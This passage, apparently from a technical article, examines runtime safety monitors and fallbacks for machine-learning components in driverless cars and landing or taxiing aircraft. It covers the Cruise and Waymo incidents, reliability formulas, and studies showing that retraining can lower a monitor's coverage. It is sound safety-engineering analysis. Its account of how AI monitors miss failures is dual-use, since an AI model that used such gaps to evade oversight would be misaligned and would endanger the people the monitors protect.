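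California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said, among other things, that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the collision. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The firm did not find that Cruise had meant to mislead them.

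### Too many requests for help

Waiting for a person works only if one is available. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reports that some of Waymo's driverless taxis switched on their hazard lights and stopped before junctions, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of the event, explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. So many cars asked at once that a backlog of requests developed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

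The AI's proposal to cross may often have been correct. The cars were slow because they waited for an answer when there was doubt, and the answers came late. The street was also a poor place to wait, particularly when emergency vehicles might need to pass.

A simple example shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose 20 people each answer one request every 30 seconds, so together they can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, they can keep up. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo's account doesn't give the size of its staff or the number of requests.)

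Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This shows that many crossings needed no lengthy intervention, but we can't tell how often the arrangement failed without knowing how many cars stalled or how long the delays lasted.

When city officials asked residents to stay off the streets, Waymo suspended its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. With this second fallback, the cars no longer needed confirmation at each junction, but Waymo used it only after the outage had continued for some time.

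Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy is to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively". Smart Cities Dive reported on 5 January 2026 that Waymo was installing the update across its fleet.

Fewer requests would shorten the queue, and if staff had nearly always approved the proposed crossing, the change would probably reduce safety only slightly. Waymo did not publish the approval rate, so outsiders can't judge the effect on safety. The update also addresses only one cause of a surge in requests. A flood or an earthquake could confuse hundreds of cars in other ways, and damage to the mobile network could cut them off from remote staff.

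A more general solution would be to decide in advance what each car does when no answer arrives. The car could send its request before it enters the junction, wait for a fixed time and then park at the side of the road. Waymo could also limit the number of cars on the road to what its staff could support in an emergency, although that would mean keeping many more staff than it needs on an ordinary day.

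Reuters reports in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) that Koopman and Missy Cummings, another specialist in automated vehicles, favour additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, to ensure that operators can handle large-scale failures. Koopman called the outage "a shot across the bow" and said an earthquake would have been a problem.

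This is compatible with his advice that the Cruise car should have waited for remote staff. Collisions are rare and seldom involve many of a company's cars at once, so a small team can respond quickly. A power cut causes the same uncertainty in hundreds of cars at once, so a fallback that works well for one car can fail for most of the fleet.

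## How much safer does the arrangement make the system?

Engineers would like to answer this question with one multiplication. If the AI component fails dangerously at a rate f, and the monitor and fallback together prevent a share c of those failures from causing harm (the coverage), the accident rate should be

f × (1 − c).

Suppose a car's AI fails dangerously once in 10,000 kilometres and the coverage is 99.9%. The car should then have one accident in 10 million kilometres. To confirm this on the road, the car would have to drive about 100 million kilometres to have even ten accidents. Measuring the failure rate and the coverage separately would take much less driving. A million kilometres would produce about 100 dangerous failures, and 10,000 simulated failures would include about ten that the protection missed.

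Companies retrain their AI often but may leave the monitor alone for years. To use the formula, engineers still need to measure both f and the coverage for each new version, because a new version may fail in ways that the monitor and fallback handle less well.

### When a better AI makes a worse car

Suppose the AI's dangerous failures are either easy or hard for the rest of the system to handle. The monitor and fallback prevent harm in 95% of the easy ones, such as not braking for a parked lorry, and in 20% of the hard ones, such as turning across the path of a fast motorcycle. The table shows failures and accidents per 10,000 kilometres for four versions of the AI.

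| Version of the AI | Easy failures | Hard failures | Accidents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 2.0 | 80% |
| Retrained | 1 | 3 | 2.45 | 39% |
| Only easy failures removed | 1 | 2 | 1.65 | 45% |
| One hard failure removed | 8 | 1 | 1.2 | 87% |

The original version causes 8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.0 accidents, and the retrained one causes 1 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.45. The retrained AI fails 60% less often, yet the car has more accidents. Engineers who reused the old coverage of 80% would predict 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 accidents, about a third of the true figure.

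Coverage can fall while the system gets safer. In the third row it drops to 45%, but the car is safer than the original because the training removed easy failures and added no hard ones. The last version has the fewest accidents, even though its AI fails nine times to the retrained AI's four. Engineers who choose between versions by the AI's own failure rate would therefore install a less safe one.

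### Coverage belongs to the AI and the monitor together

Popov and Strigini (2010) showed in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* that an ordinary program and its checker cannot be assumed to fail independently. Experiments had already shown this for two programs written independently for the same job, so engineers knew not to multiply those programs' failure rates. They trusted checkers more because a checker is usually simpler than the program it checks and does a different job.

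One of their examples is a program that calculates the sine of an angle. The checker raises an alarm if the answer is above 1 or noticeably larger than the angle itself. For an angle of 1 radian, the correct answer is about 0.84, and the checker would catch an answer of 1.2 but accept 0.2. The same checker therefore has high coverage for a program whose bugs make the answers far too large, and zero coverage for one whose bugs make them too small. Coverage can't be measured for the checker alone, because it also depends on the program's bugs.

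Averages can also be misleading when the AI stays the same. Suppose a car spends half its time in dry weather, where the AI fails in 1 of every 1,000 decisions and the coverage is 90%. It spends the other half in rain, where the AI fails in 9 of every 1,000 and the coverage is 50%. The average failure rate is 5 per 1,000 and the average coverage is 70%, so calculating from the averages gives 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 undetected failures per 1,000 decisions. The true figure is (1 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.5)/2 = 2.3, because most failures happen in the rain, where the monitor detects a smaller share of them.

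In general, if θ is the AI's failure rate in a given situation and C is the coverage there, then

undetected failures = mean(θ) × (1 − mean(C)) − cov(θ, C).

The covariance, cov(θ, C), is negative when the monitor does worst where the AI does worst, as in the rain, and the simple product is then too low. If the two coverage figures were swapped, so that the monitor did best in the rain, the true rate would be only 0.7. Popov and Strigini stress that engineers usually don't know the covariance's sign, so they can't treat the simple product as an upper or lower limit. Engineers can avoid the error from covariance by weighting the monitor's coverage in each condition by that condition's share of the AI's failures instead of its share of the driving.

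We can be certain in advance that an update won't make the system worse only if it corrects some failures without adding any elsewhere. A programmer who fixes one line of code can sometimes argue that the change meets this condition. This is much harder to argue for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the original problem.

Popov and Strigini's argument also limits what engineers can learn from fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults and counting how many the protection handles. The method can work for the effects of cosmic rays on a computer. Stronger radiation of the same mix makes faults more frequent, but there is no reason to think it changes their kind. Nobody has a comparable argument for design faults, and a neural network's errors seem no easier to imitate. When Bansal and colleagues replayed an empty-road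 drive with an obstacle added, their protected cars stopped every time, but that result measures coverage for only one artificial error.

### Five versions of one driver

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether retraining can make a car with a safety monitor less safe. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions of it during training. The monitor stayed the same throughout and used no machine learning. It tracked objects with lidar, estimated their relative speed and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close.

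Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which varied the details of the drive. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A drive ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

The researchers ran every drive without the monitor and recorded the network's actions. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. The replay shows whether the monitor would have prevented that particular crash. If the monitor could have braked at any point in a repeated drive, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never encountered the hazard.

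The second and fifth versions give the clearest comparison. In each cell, the figure for version 2 comes first.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor | Change with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Pedestrians doubled | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| Vehicles doubled | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
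| Both doubled | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

At every level of traffic, the network became a better driver but the protected car crashed more often. Each level had 600 drives, with at most one crash per drive, so the 4% rise could easily be chance. The average rise of 13% is less likely to be chance, and the fall in coverage is far too large to be chance alone. If engineers had measured coverage on version 2 and reused it for version 5, they would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre. The actual rate was 0.174, so their prediction would have been 39% too low.

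Training helped overall, since the protected car crashed less with version 5 than with version 1. But of the five versions, version 2 made the protected car safest at every level of traffic. A company that compared version 5 only with version 4 would have missed this, because version 5 was better than version 4 both with and without the monitor.

Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their network drove very poorly. In default traffic, even version 5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres alone and once every 8 kilometres with the monitor. A more mature network might have a quite different mix of failures. The study also followed only one course of training. It counted a slow bump into a fence the same as a fast collision with pedestrians, so braking that made a crash less severe without preventing it did not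 count as an improvement.

Nobody appears to have published a replication with a more capable driver. This is a serious gap, because the study's practical conclusion is that engineers have to reassess the whole protected system every time the AI changes, which is a lot of work. But until someone shows that the effect is rare in mature systems, engineers can't assume in a safety argument that it is.

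Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training the network on the monitor's alarms would reduce coverage further. It probably would, because the training would mainly remove failures that the monitor can detect and leave the hard ones. Neural Simplex retrains its network on rejected actions, so its coverage should fall if its monitor misses some kinds of failure. The system would still become safer as long as retraining added no hard failures.

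An engineer interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) complained that projects had moved responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when it should rest on the two together. The simulated crashes support that view for any monitor with known gaps.

### A multiplication that survives retraining

Engineers can still multiply two numbers if they replace coverage with a different quantity. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it might have no dangerous faults. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of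 code and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up.

Let pA be the probability that A fails when the system needs it, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never fails. A system failure therefore requires that A fails and that B is imperfect.
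2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. It is the same in every situation, so it gives no information about whether A will fail in this one.

The probability of a system failure is therefore at most pA × pB. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would not give a valid bound, because a difficult situation may defeat both channels at once. The bound holds here because the second step already includes the assumption that such a situation defeats both.

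In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and one mistake may spoil both estimates. If A fails in testing because the engineers misunderstood what the system had to do, B may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both channels:

probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

They suggest plausible values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB. The product of pA and pB is then also 1 in 100,000, so the total is about 2 in 100,000. Making pB a hundred times smaller would only halve the total, because C would remain. Assessors of British nuclear systems work to a recommended limit of 1 in 100,000 for common causes, however good the evidence looks.

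By the same reasoning, an AI component with a monitor has a rate of missed failures of at most M + f × pB, where M is the rate due to shared parts such as sensors. Retraining the AI changes f but not pB, so engineers can reuse their estimate of pB for each new version, whereas the coverage formula only appeared to allow such reuse.

The condition is strict, however. A monitor with a known gap is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound is no lower than it would be without the monitor. This would be true of Terrosi and colleagues' lidar monitor, even though it prevented more than half of the crashes. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to "quasi-perfect" channels in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but a monitor that misses 40% of crashes is not close to quasi-perfect either.

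A designer can still claim some safety benefit by limiting the claim of possible perfection to one kind of failure. Bansal and colleagues can calculate which stationary obstacles their lidar program will detect, so the claim is at least reasonable for those obstacles. Suppose the AI misses such an obstacle 8 times in 10,000 kilometres and makes 2 other dangerous errors, and pB is 1 in 100. If we leave aside shared causes and count both of the other errors as accidents, the bound is 8 × 0.01 + 2 = 2.08 accidents, of which missed obstacles contribute only 0.08.

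Littlewood and Rushby's formula for monitored systems concerns only whether an alarm sounds. A larger system then has to respond, and if its fallback can't stop the car on ice, a perfect alarm won't prevent a collision. To bound accidents, engineers also need the same confidence in the safe-output controller and the fallback as in the monitor.

A pB of 1 in 100 is also less reassuring than it looks. It measures how strongly assessors suspect a flaw in the monitor, and all cars with the same monitor share any flaw. Most fleets built this way would have no failures from a flawed monitor, but an unlucky fleet could have them as often as the AI made mistakes. The evidence for a low pB comes from formal proofs and failure-free tests. A single test failure invalidates the claim, and the engineers have to replace the monitor.

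### Accidents that the protection causes

The calculations so far count only the harm that the arrangement fails to prevent. Terrosi and colleagues set up their simulation so that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one. They note that on real roads, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Because a monitor can cause harm in this way, its contribution to safety can be negative on the scale used in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022).

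With either of the first two versions of the AI in the worked example, if the monitor also raises 100 false alarms in 10,000 kilometres and one in 50 of them causes an accident, the false alarms add 2 accidents.

| Version of the AI | Accidents without the monitor | Accidents with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2.0 + 2 = 4.0 |
| Retrained | 4 | 2.45 + 2 = 4.45 |

The monitor was clearly worth having with the original AI, but the retrained AI is slightly safer without it. False alarms do as much damage as before, while the remaining failures are fewer and mostly hard to prevent. An alternative to removing the monitor is to use a gentler fallback, which would reduce the harm from each false alarm. If only one false alarm in 200 caused an accident, the retrained car would have 2.95 accidents with the monitor and 4 without it.

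False alarms were frequent enough in Terrosi and colleagues' study for this to matter. With version 5 and doubled vehicles, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.8% of time steps, or about five a minute. At the car's top speed of 50 kilometres per hour, that is nearly six per kilometre. The monitor prevented about 0.3 crashes per kilometre, so it would have caused more crashes than it prevented if more than about one in 19 of these alarms had led to a crash. Many of the alarms probably came in runs during the same event, so there would be fewer separate braking events. Terrosi and colleagues add that a better driver may learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that still trigger the brakes.

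Needless interventions also reduce availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which tested monitors for aircraft that use cameras to land, concludes that individual monitors still leave availability too low for safety-critical use.

False alarms are harder to offset than missed failures, which cause harm only if the AI fails first. A false alarm can cause harm even when the AI makes no mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that causes missed failures may be acceptable, but that where a false alarm is dangerous, the chance of a flaw that causes one may have to be as low as 1 in a million. This limit can be looser if testing shows that even a flawed monitor would seldom raise a false alarm.

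Two incidents in their paper show how much depends on what the monitor checks and how the system responds when a check fails. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible and as a sign that the aircraft's data connection had failed. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have helped.

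The second incident shows the danger of suppressing alarms. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfer between tanks. The aircraft used whichever appeared healthier, but a fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this rule to avoid false alarms.

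The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended letting the separate device trigger the low-fuel warning in every case. Littlewood and Rushby would also change the monitor to check for fuel in the wrong tanks. That alarm could have sounded much earlier in the flight, and they expect it would rarely sound without cause. A false alarm would do little harm, because the pilots would only have to run their usual fuel checks.

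## How is the arbitration tested?

Engineers can test a protected system at three levels. They can check whether the monitor's verdicts are right, whether the safe-output controller makes the intended choice for each verdict, and whether the complete system causes less harm than the AI component would on its own. A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

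Researchers often test a monitor on how well it detects inputs unlike the training data. They mix ordinary images with images of new objects, or with images they have blurred or darkened, and count how many of the unusual ones the monitor rejects. Ferreira and colleagues object that an unfamiliar input need not cause an error. A network may interpret a darkened image correctly and misinterpret an ordinary one. They report that most monitors of this kind miss many errors and reject many correct outputs when researchers score them on detecting the network's errors.

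For some tasks, engineers also have to decide how large an error counts as a failure. A predicted steering angle, for example, is always off by some amount.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guérin and colleagues proposed three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) that depend on consequences, not familiarity. For each situation in a test, engineers give the system a safety score S and a mission score M. Let S₀ and M₀ be the scores with the AI alone, S₁ and M₁ the scores with the monitor added, and S* the safety score if the AI made no errors. Averaged over the whole test,

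safety gain = mean(S₁ − S₀)

residual hazard = mean(S* − S₁)

availability cost = mean(M₀ − M₁).

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to mean(S* − S₀), the hazard of the AI alone. In the simplest version, every output is either right or wrong, and a rejected output counts as safe. The safety gain is then the share of all outputs that are wrong and rejected, the residual hazard is the share that are wrong and accepted, and the availability cost is the share that are right and rejected.

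Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. The monitor rejects 80 of the wrong decisions and 90 of the right ones. The first column of figures covers only these verdicts, while the second also includes the results of the fallback. Among the rejected decisions, the fallback fails to prevent harm in 20 of the 80 cases where the AI was wrong and causes harm in 3 of the 90 where it was right.

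| | Verdicts only | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 80/1,000 = 0.080 | (100 − 43)/1,000 = 0.057 |
| Residual hazard | 20/1,000 = 0.020 | (20 + 20 + 3)/1,000 = 0.043 |
| Availability cost | 90/1,000 = 0.090 | 90/1,000 = 0.090 |

The residual hazard more than doubles, although the monitor is the same. The result also depends on how engineers score each error. A car that mistakes a 30 limit for a 20 limit loses a little time, but one that mistakes a stop sign for a 30 limit may cause a crash.

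Guérin and colleagues measured the difference in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers damaged the camera image in one of twelve ways, such as smoke or sun flare. The monitor raised an alarm if the contrast fell too low or if objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible, and any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The researchers did 53 runs of 220 frames each.

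| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Scored on accidents and stops | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured frame by frame, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors and seldom rejected a good output. Over whole runs, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's availability by 80%. Much of that loss came from the stopping rule, which ended the drive after a single alarm. If 1% of frames caused a false alarm, independently of one another, 89% of the runs would contain at least one. The same monitor would probably have reduced availability much less with a rule for handing control back, so the 80% figure reflects the stopping rule as well as the monitor.

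In another experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone from an aerial photograph. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on individual zones, but only a third when scored on the zone the drone finally chose. A needless rejection is dangerous here because a drone with no zones left opens its parachute wherever it is.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues used the simple version of the measures in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). Their AI component is a network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew its outline too inaccurately.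 The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so the initial hazard was 0.202.

Three monitors run in series. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits the designers planned for the approach, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees. The second measures simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects values that were extreme in the training data. The third compares values from the network's last layer before the output with those that accompanied correct detections during training.

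The last two columns of the table, calculated from the study's figures, compare the share of errors each arrangement caught with the share it would have caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 21% |
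| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 11% |
| Position and internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 28% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 41% |

Together the monitors rejected about half of the errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3. But they rejected 41% of all the images to do it, and the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Only the internal monitor did much better than chance. (In the experiments of Guérin and colleagues with small photographs, one monitor rejected 22.8% of the images and caught 22.8% of the errors, exactly as a random choice would.)

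Dario and colleagues note that the gains of the separate monitors nearly add up, and they take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But independent random rejections would add up in much the same way, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. A better defence of the position monitor is that it is meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions the designers planned for, so it may be right to reject an image from outside them even if the network happens to read it correctly.

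The results changed when the researchers damaged the images with five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths. The position monitor can't detect such damage, so they tested only the other two monitors.

| Damage | Network wrong | Image monitor: errors caught, availability cost | Internal monitor: errors caught, availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strongest | 29% | 96%, 0.666 | 27%, 0.090 |
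| Random noise, strongest | 82% | 100%, 0.184 | 6%, 0.085 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16%, 0.134 | 16%, 0.108 |

The image monitor was barely better than chance on ordinary images, but it caught nearly all the errors in many of the tests on damaged images. In five of the 15 tests, it did so by rejecting every image. That is sensible under heavy noise, where the network is nearly always wrong. In fog, however, the network was right on 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected 94% of those. The internal monitor became much less useful, probably because the damage disturbed the network values it relies on. Neither monitor reliably caught errors on images with frosted blur.

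Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such images are rare. But fog is not rare at some airports, and an aircraft there would depend almost entirely on its fallback. Their study doesn't include a fallback or a landing. They evaluate each image separately, so a residual hazard of 0.105 is a share of images, not an accident rate.

Averages over a whole test set can also hide the conditions in which a monitor performs poorly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) groups driving images by human-readable conditions, such as a clear day on a city street, and counts the perception errors in each group. This shows testers which conditions have too few images for a precise error rate. An error rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point in a group of 2,000 images, but 6 points in a group of 50. The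 groups also serve as a monitor, which Salvi and colleagues report increased safety more than other monitors did on their driving data while maintaining availability.

### Testing the switch without the AI

Most tests of the safe-output controller don't need a neural network. A test program supplies invented outputs, verdicts and fallback signals, and compares each of the controller's choices with the one the designers specified. The table gives a possible specification for a car. An output is "valid" if it has arrived on time, has the right format and matches its verdict, though it may still be a bad choice.

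| Verdict | AI's output | Fallback | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Valid | Working | Use the AI's output |
| Accept | Valid | Failed | Use the AI's output, slow down and end the trip |
| Accept | Invalid | Working | Use the fallback and report a monitor fault |
| Accept | Invalid | Failed | Emergency stop |
| Reject | Valid | Working | Use the fallback |
| Reject | Valid | Failed | Emergency stop |
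| Reject | Invalid | Working | Use the fallback |
| Reject | Invalid | Failed | Emergency stop |

The second row is easy to forget because the car still drives normally. But it has lost its protection, and it can reach a safe place far more easily while the AI still works. The emergency stop must not depend on the part that failed. For instance, if the fallback has lost its brakes, the stop needs another way to brake.

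Allowing for a missing verdict adds four rows. If two monitors can each accept, reject or return no verdict, there are nine combinations and 36 rows. Contradictory verdicts need particular care because two teams may have assumed different rules for them.

Testers then vary the timing. If verdicts are due within 90 milliseconds, they send one after 89, one after 90 and one after 91. They also send an approval of the previous output while the current one is still waiting, send the same verdict twice, and reverse the order of two messages. An old approval must never release a new output. The test record has to show which component produced each output. Evaluators of Claude Fable 5 initially struggled to establish this.

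The takeover needs its own tests, since switching between two safe commands can cause a dangerous jolt. Testers should force the switch at high speed, in the middle of a bend, and when the two commands differ most, and measure how abruptly the steering and braking change.

A test that always starts the fallback afresh would miss jolts caused by corrections the fallback builds up while the AI is driving. Suppose the fallback is a simple speed program that runs in the background and adds 0.1 metres per second squared of acceleration for every second in which the car is 1 metre per second too slow. If the AI drives 2 metres per second below the program's target for 20 seconds, the program will have built up 4 metres per second squared by the time it takes over, and the car would surge forward in response to an alarm.

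*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) leaves harmful transients of this kind to future work. In the paper, a monitor chooses whether an aircraft taxis with one of two networks or a conventional fallback. The system has a rule against rapid switching. In the paper's example, the second network may take over only if it has been inactive for 20 seconds and the camera image has been fuzzy for 10 seconds.

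Engineers can test such a rule by holding the input near its threshold and counting how often the system switches. They should also look for inputs that defeat the rule. For example, if the image is repeatedly fuzzy for nine seconds and then clear for one, the 10-second condition is never met, even though the image is bad 90% of the time.

Finally, engineers should test the fallback on the real machine, because a simulated "working" signal doesn't show that the brakes respond. They can disconnect the AI on a test track and check that the fallback brings the vehicle to a safe state. If it succeeds in 300 drills out of 300, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under those conditions. The drills should resemble real alarms. A fallback that passes every drill in dry weather, with the AI's computer running normally, may still fail in the rain or after a power fault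 that disables both the computer and the fallback.

### What formal verification can add

Single decisions are quick to test, but the safe-output controller's choice also depends on the sequence of events, because it may count recent alarms or wait before a hand-back. With 12 possible inputs at each step, there are about 62 billion ten-step sequences. A computer running a million steps a second would need about a week to test them all, and at ten decisions a second, each sequence would cover only one second of driving.

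A model checker, a program that searches all the states a design can reach, avoids most of this repetition. Suppose the safe-output controller stores which component is in charge (2 possibilities), the last two verdicts (9) and a countdown to hand-back (50). That makes 2 × 9 × 50 = 900 states. With 12 possible inputs in each state, there are only 10,800 steps to check, and they cover sequences of any length. The checker can then prove, for example, that no sequence lets a rejected output through. As with Simplex, the proof holds whatever the AI produces.

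*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that taxis by camera. Cofer's team at the aerospace company Collins wrote formal specifications for the part that selects a monitor and the part that chooses the response. A tool then generated both parts, together with a proof that they meet the specifications. The team also used a tool called AGREE to verify contracts between the parts, in which each part guarantees certain behaviour as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions.

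Goodloe argues in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that runtime checks must themselves be trustworthy if they are to protect a system that engineers can't assure by conventional means. Formal methods are most useful for small switching logic, which is a good target for proof. They can't show whether the specification was wise, and an unwise specification was the problem with the monitor that blanked the A300 pilots' displays. Engineers also still have to test the hardware assumptions that timing proofs depend on.

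### Recorded images and moving vehicles

Testing perception offline, on recorded images, takes the fewest resources. Ferreira and colleagues cite Haq and colleagues, who found that offline tests gave more optimistic results than tests in a simulator. Offline tests could not reveal several safety violations that appeared in simulation.

A likely reason is that the AI's steering doesn't change the recorded images. Suppose a network steers half a degree to one side. On a recording of a good driver, every error is small, and the next image again shows the car in the middle of its lane. At 15 metres per second, a real car with that heading error would drift 1.3 metres in ten seconds. Its camera would then show the road from an angle that may be rare in the training data, so the next error can be larger.

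Engineers who rely on offline scores can reject a usable component as well as accept a dangerous one. He and Schumann found that one of their two networks slightly misjudged the aircraft's position on one side of the centre line, and the other misjudged it considerably on the opposite side. Both performed satisfactorily in complete taxi runs because the steering program tolerated the errors. Engineers therefore need tests in which the component's output affects its next input.

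Paired runs, which play the same scenario with and without a monitor, are the most informative of these tests. Ferreira and colleagues describe driving simulations in which Stocco and colleagues used this method. Comparing the runs shows when the monitor prevented dangerous behaviour and when it intervened unnecessarily.

Suppose 100 paired scenarios give these results:

| | No crash with protection | Crash with protection |
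|---|---|---|
| No crash without protection | 78 | 2 |
| Crash without protection | 14 | 6 |

The totals show only that crashes fell from 20 to 8. Comparing the runs in pairs also reveals two crashes that the protection caused, which engineers would want to examine first. Pairing is harder when an early intervention changes everything that follows. Terrosi and colleagues limited this problem by letting their monitor brake only shortly before a recorded crash.

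### Taxiing with and without protection

Cofer's demonstration applies the same idea to a taxiing aircraft. It was part of a DARPA programme and used a system from Boeing. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and the aircraft steers by that estimate.

Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional methods. The preferred one adds up velocity measurements from GPS. Its error grows with time. For example, a sideways velocity error of 0.1 metres per second becomes a distance error of 3 metres in 30 seconds. A second monitor uses ordinary image processing to find the painted line and can reset the first. The third adds up accelerations and takes over when neither of the others is available. At each moment the system uses the monitor with the highest confidence.

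A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. Its role is to help the aircraft recover after slowing or stopping. A familiarity score is better used for recovery than as an emergency trigger, because a mistake is less urgent while the aircraft is slow and the other monitors are still checking its position.

The safe-output controller has three commands: normal, slow and halt. It uses the aircraft's current position and the position where the aircraft would stop if it braked. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network's estimate to improve or the monitors' confidence to increase. The aircraft therefore makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard.

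To produce failures, the team trained the network on images from the wrong time of day. They trained one version on only morning images and had it taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and trained another on only afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. They ran the morning version with and without protection. In the protected runs of both versions, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Ferreira and colleagues report that the protection stopped the network every time it would have taken the aircraft off the runway.

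This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but Cofer's slides give neither the number of runs nor the number of unnecessary stops. The bad training also produced only one broad kind of failure, network errors in unfamiliar light. Light doesn't affect the distance monitors that rely on GPS and acceleration, so the test suited them. Faults that affect the monitors themselves, such as a GPS error during poor visibility, would be a harder test.

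Failures in service may also develop slowly. In their taxiing tests, Sinha and colleagues began degrading the camera image at a random moment between 13 and 19 seconds into the run and increased the degradation over five seconds. A gradual fault tests timing better than a sudden one, because the aircraft may already be drifting by the time the monitor confirms the fault.

Testers can search for failures instead of choosing test cases by hand. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used automated search in a flight simulator to find conditions in which Boeing's taxiing network fails. A program by He and Schumann builds a statistical model from completed runs, then chooses the next test whose result should improve the model most.

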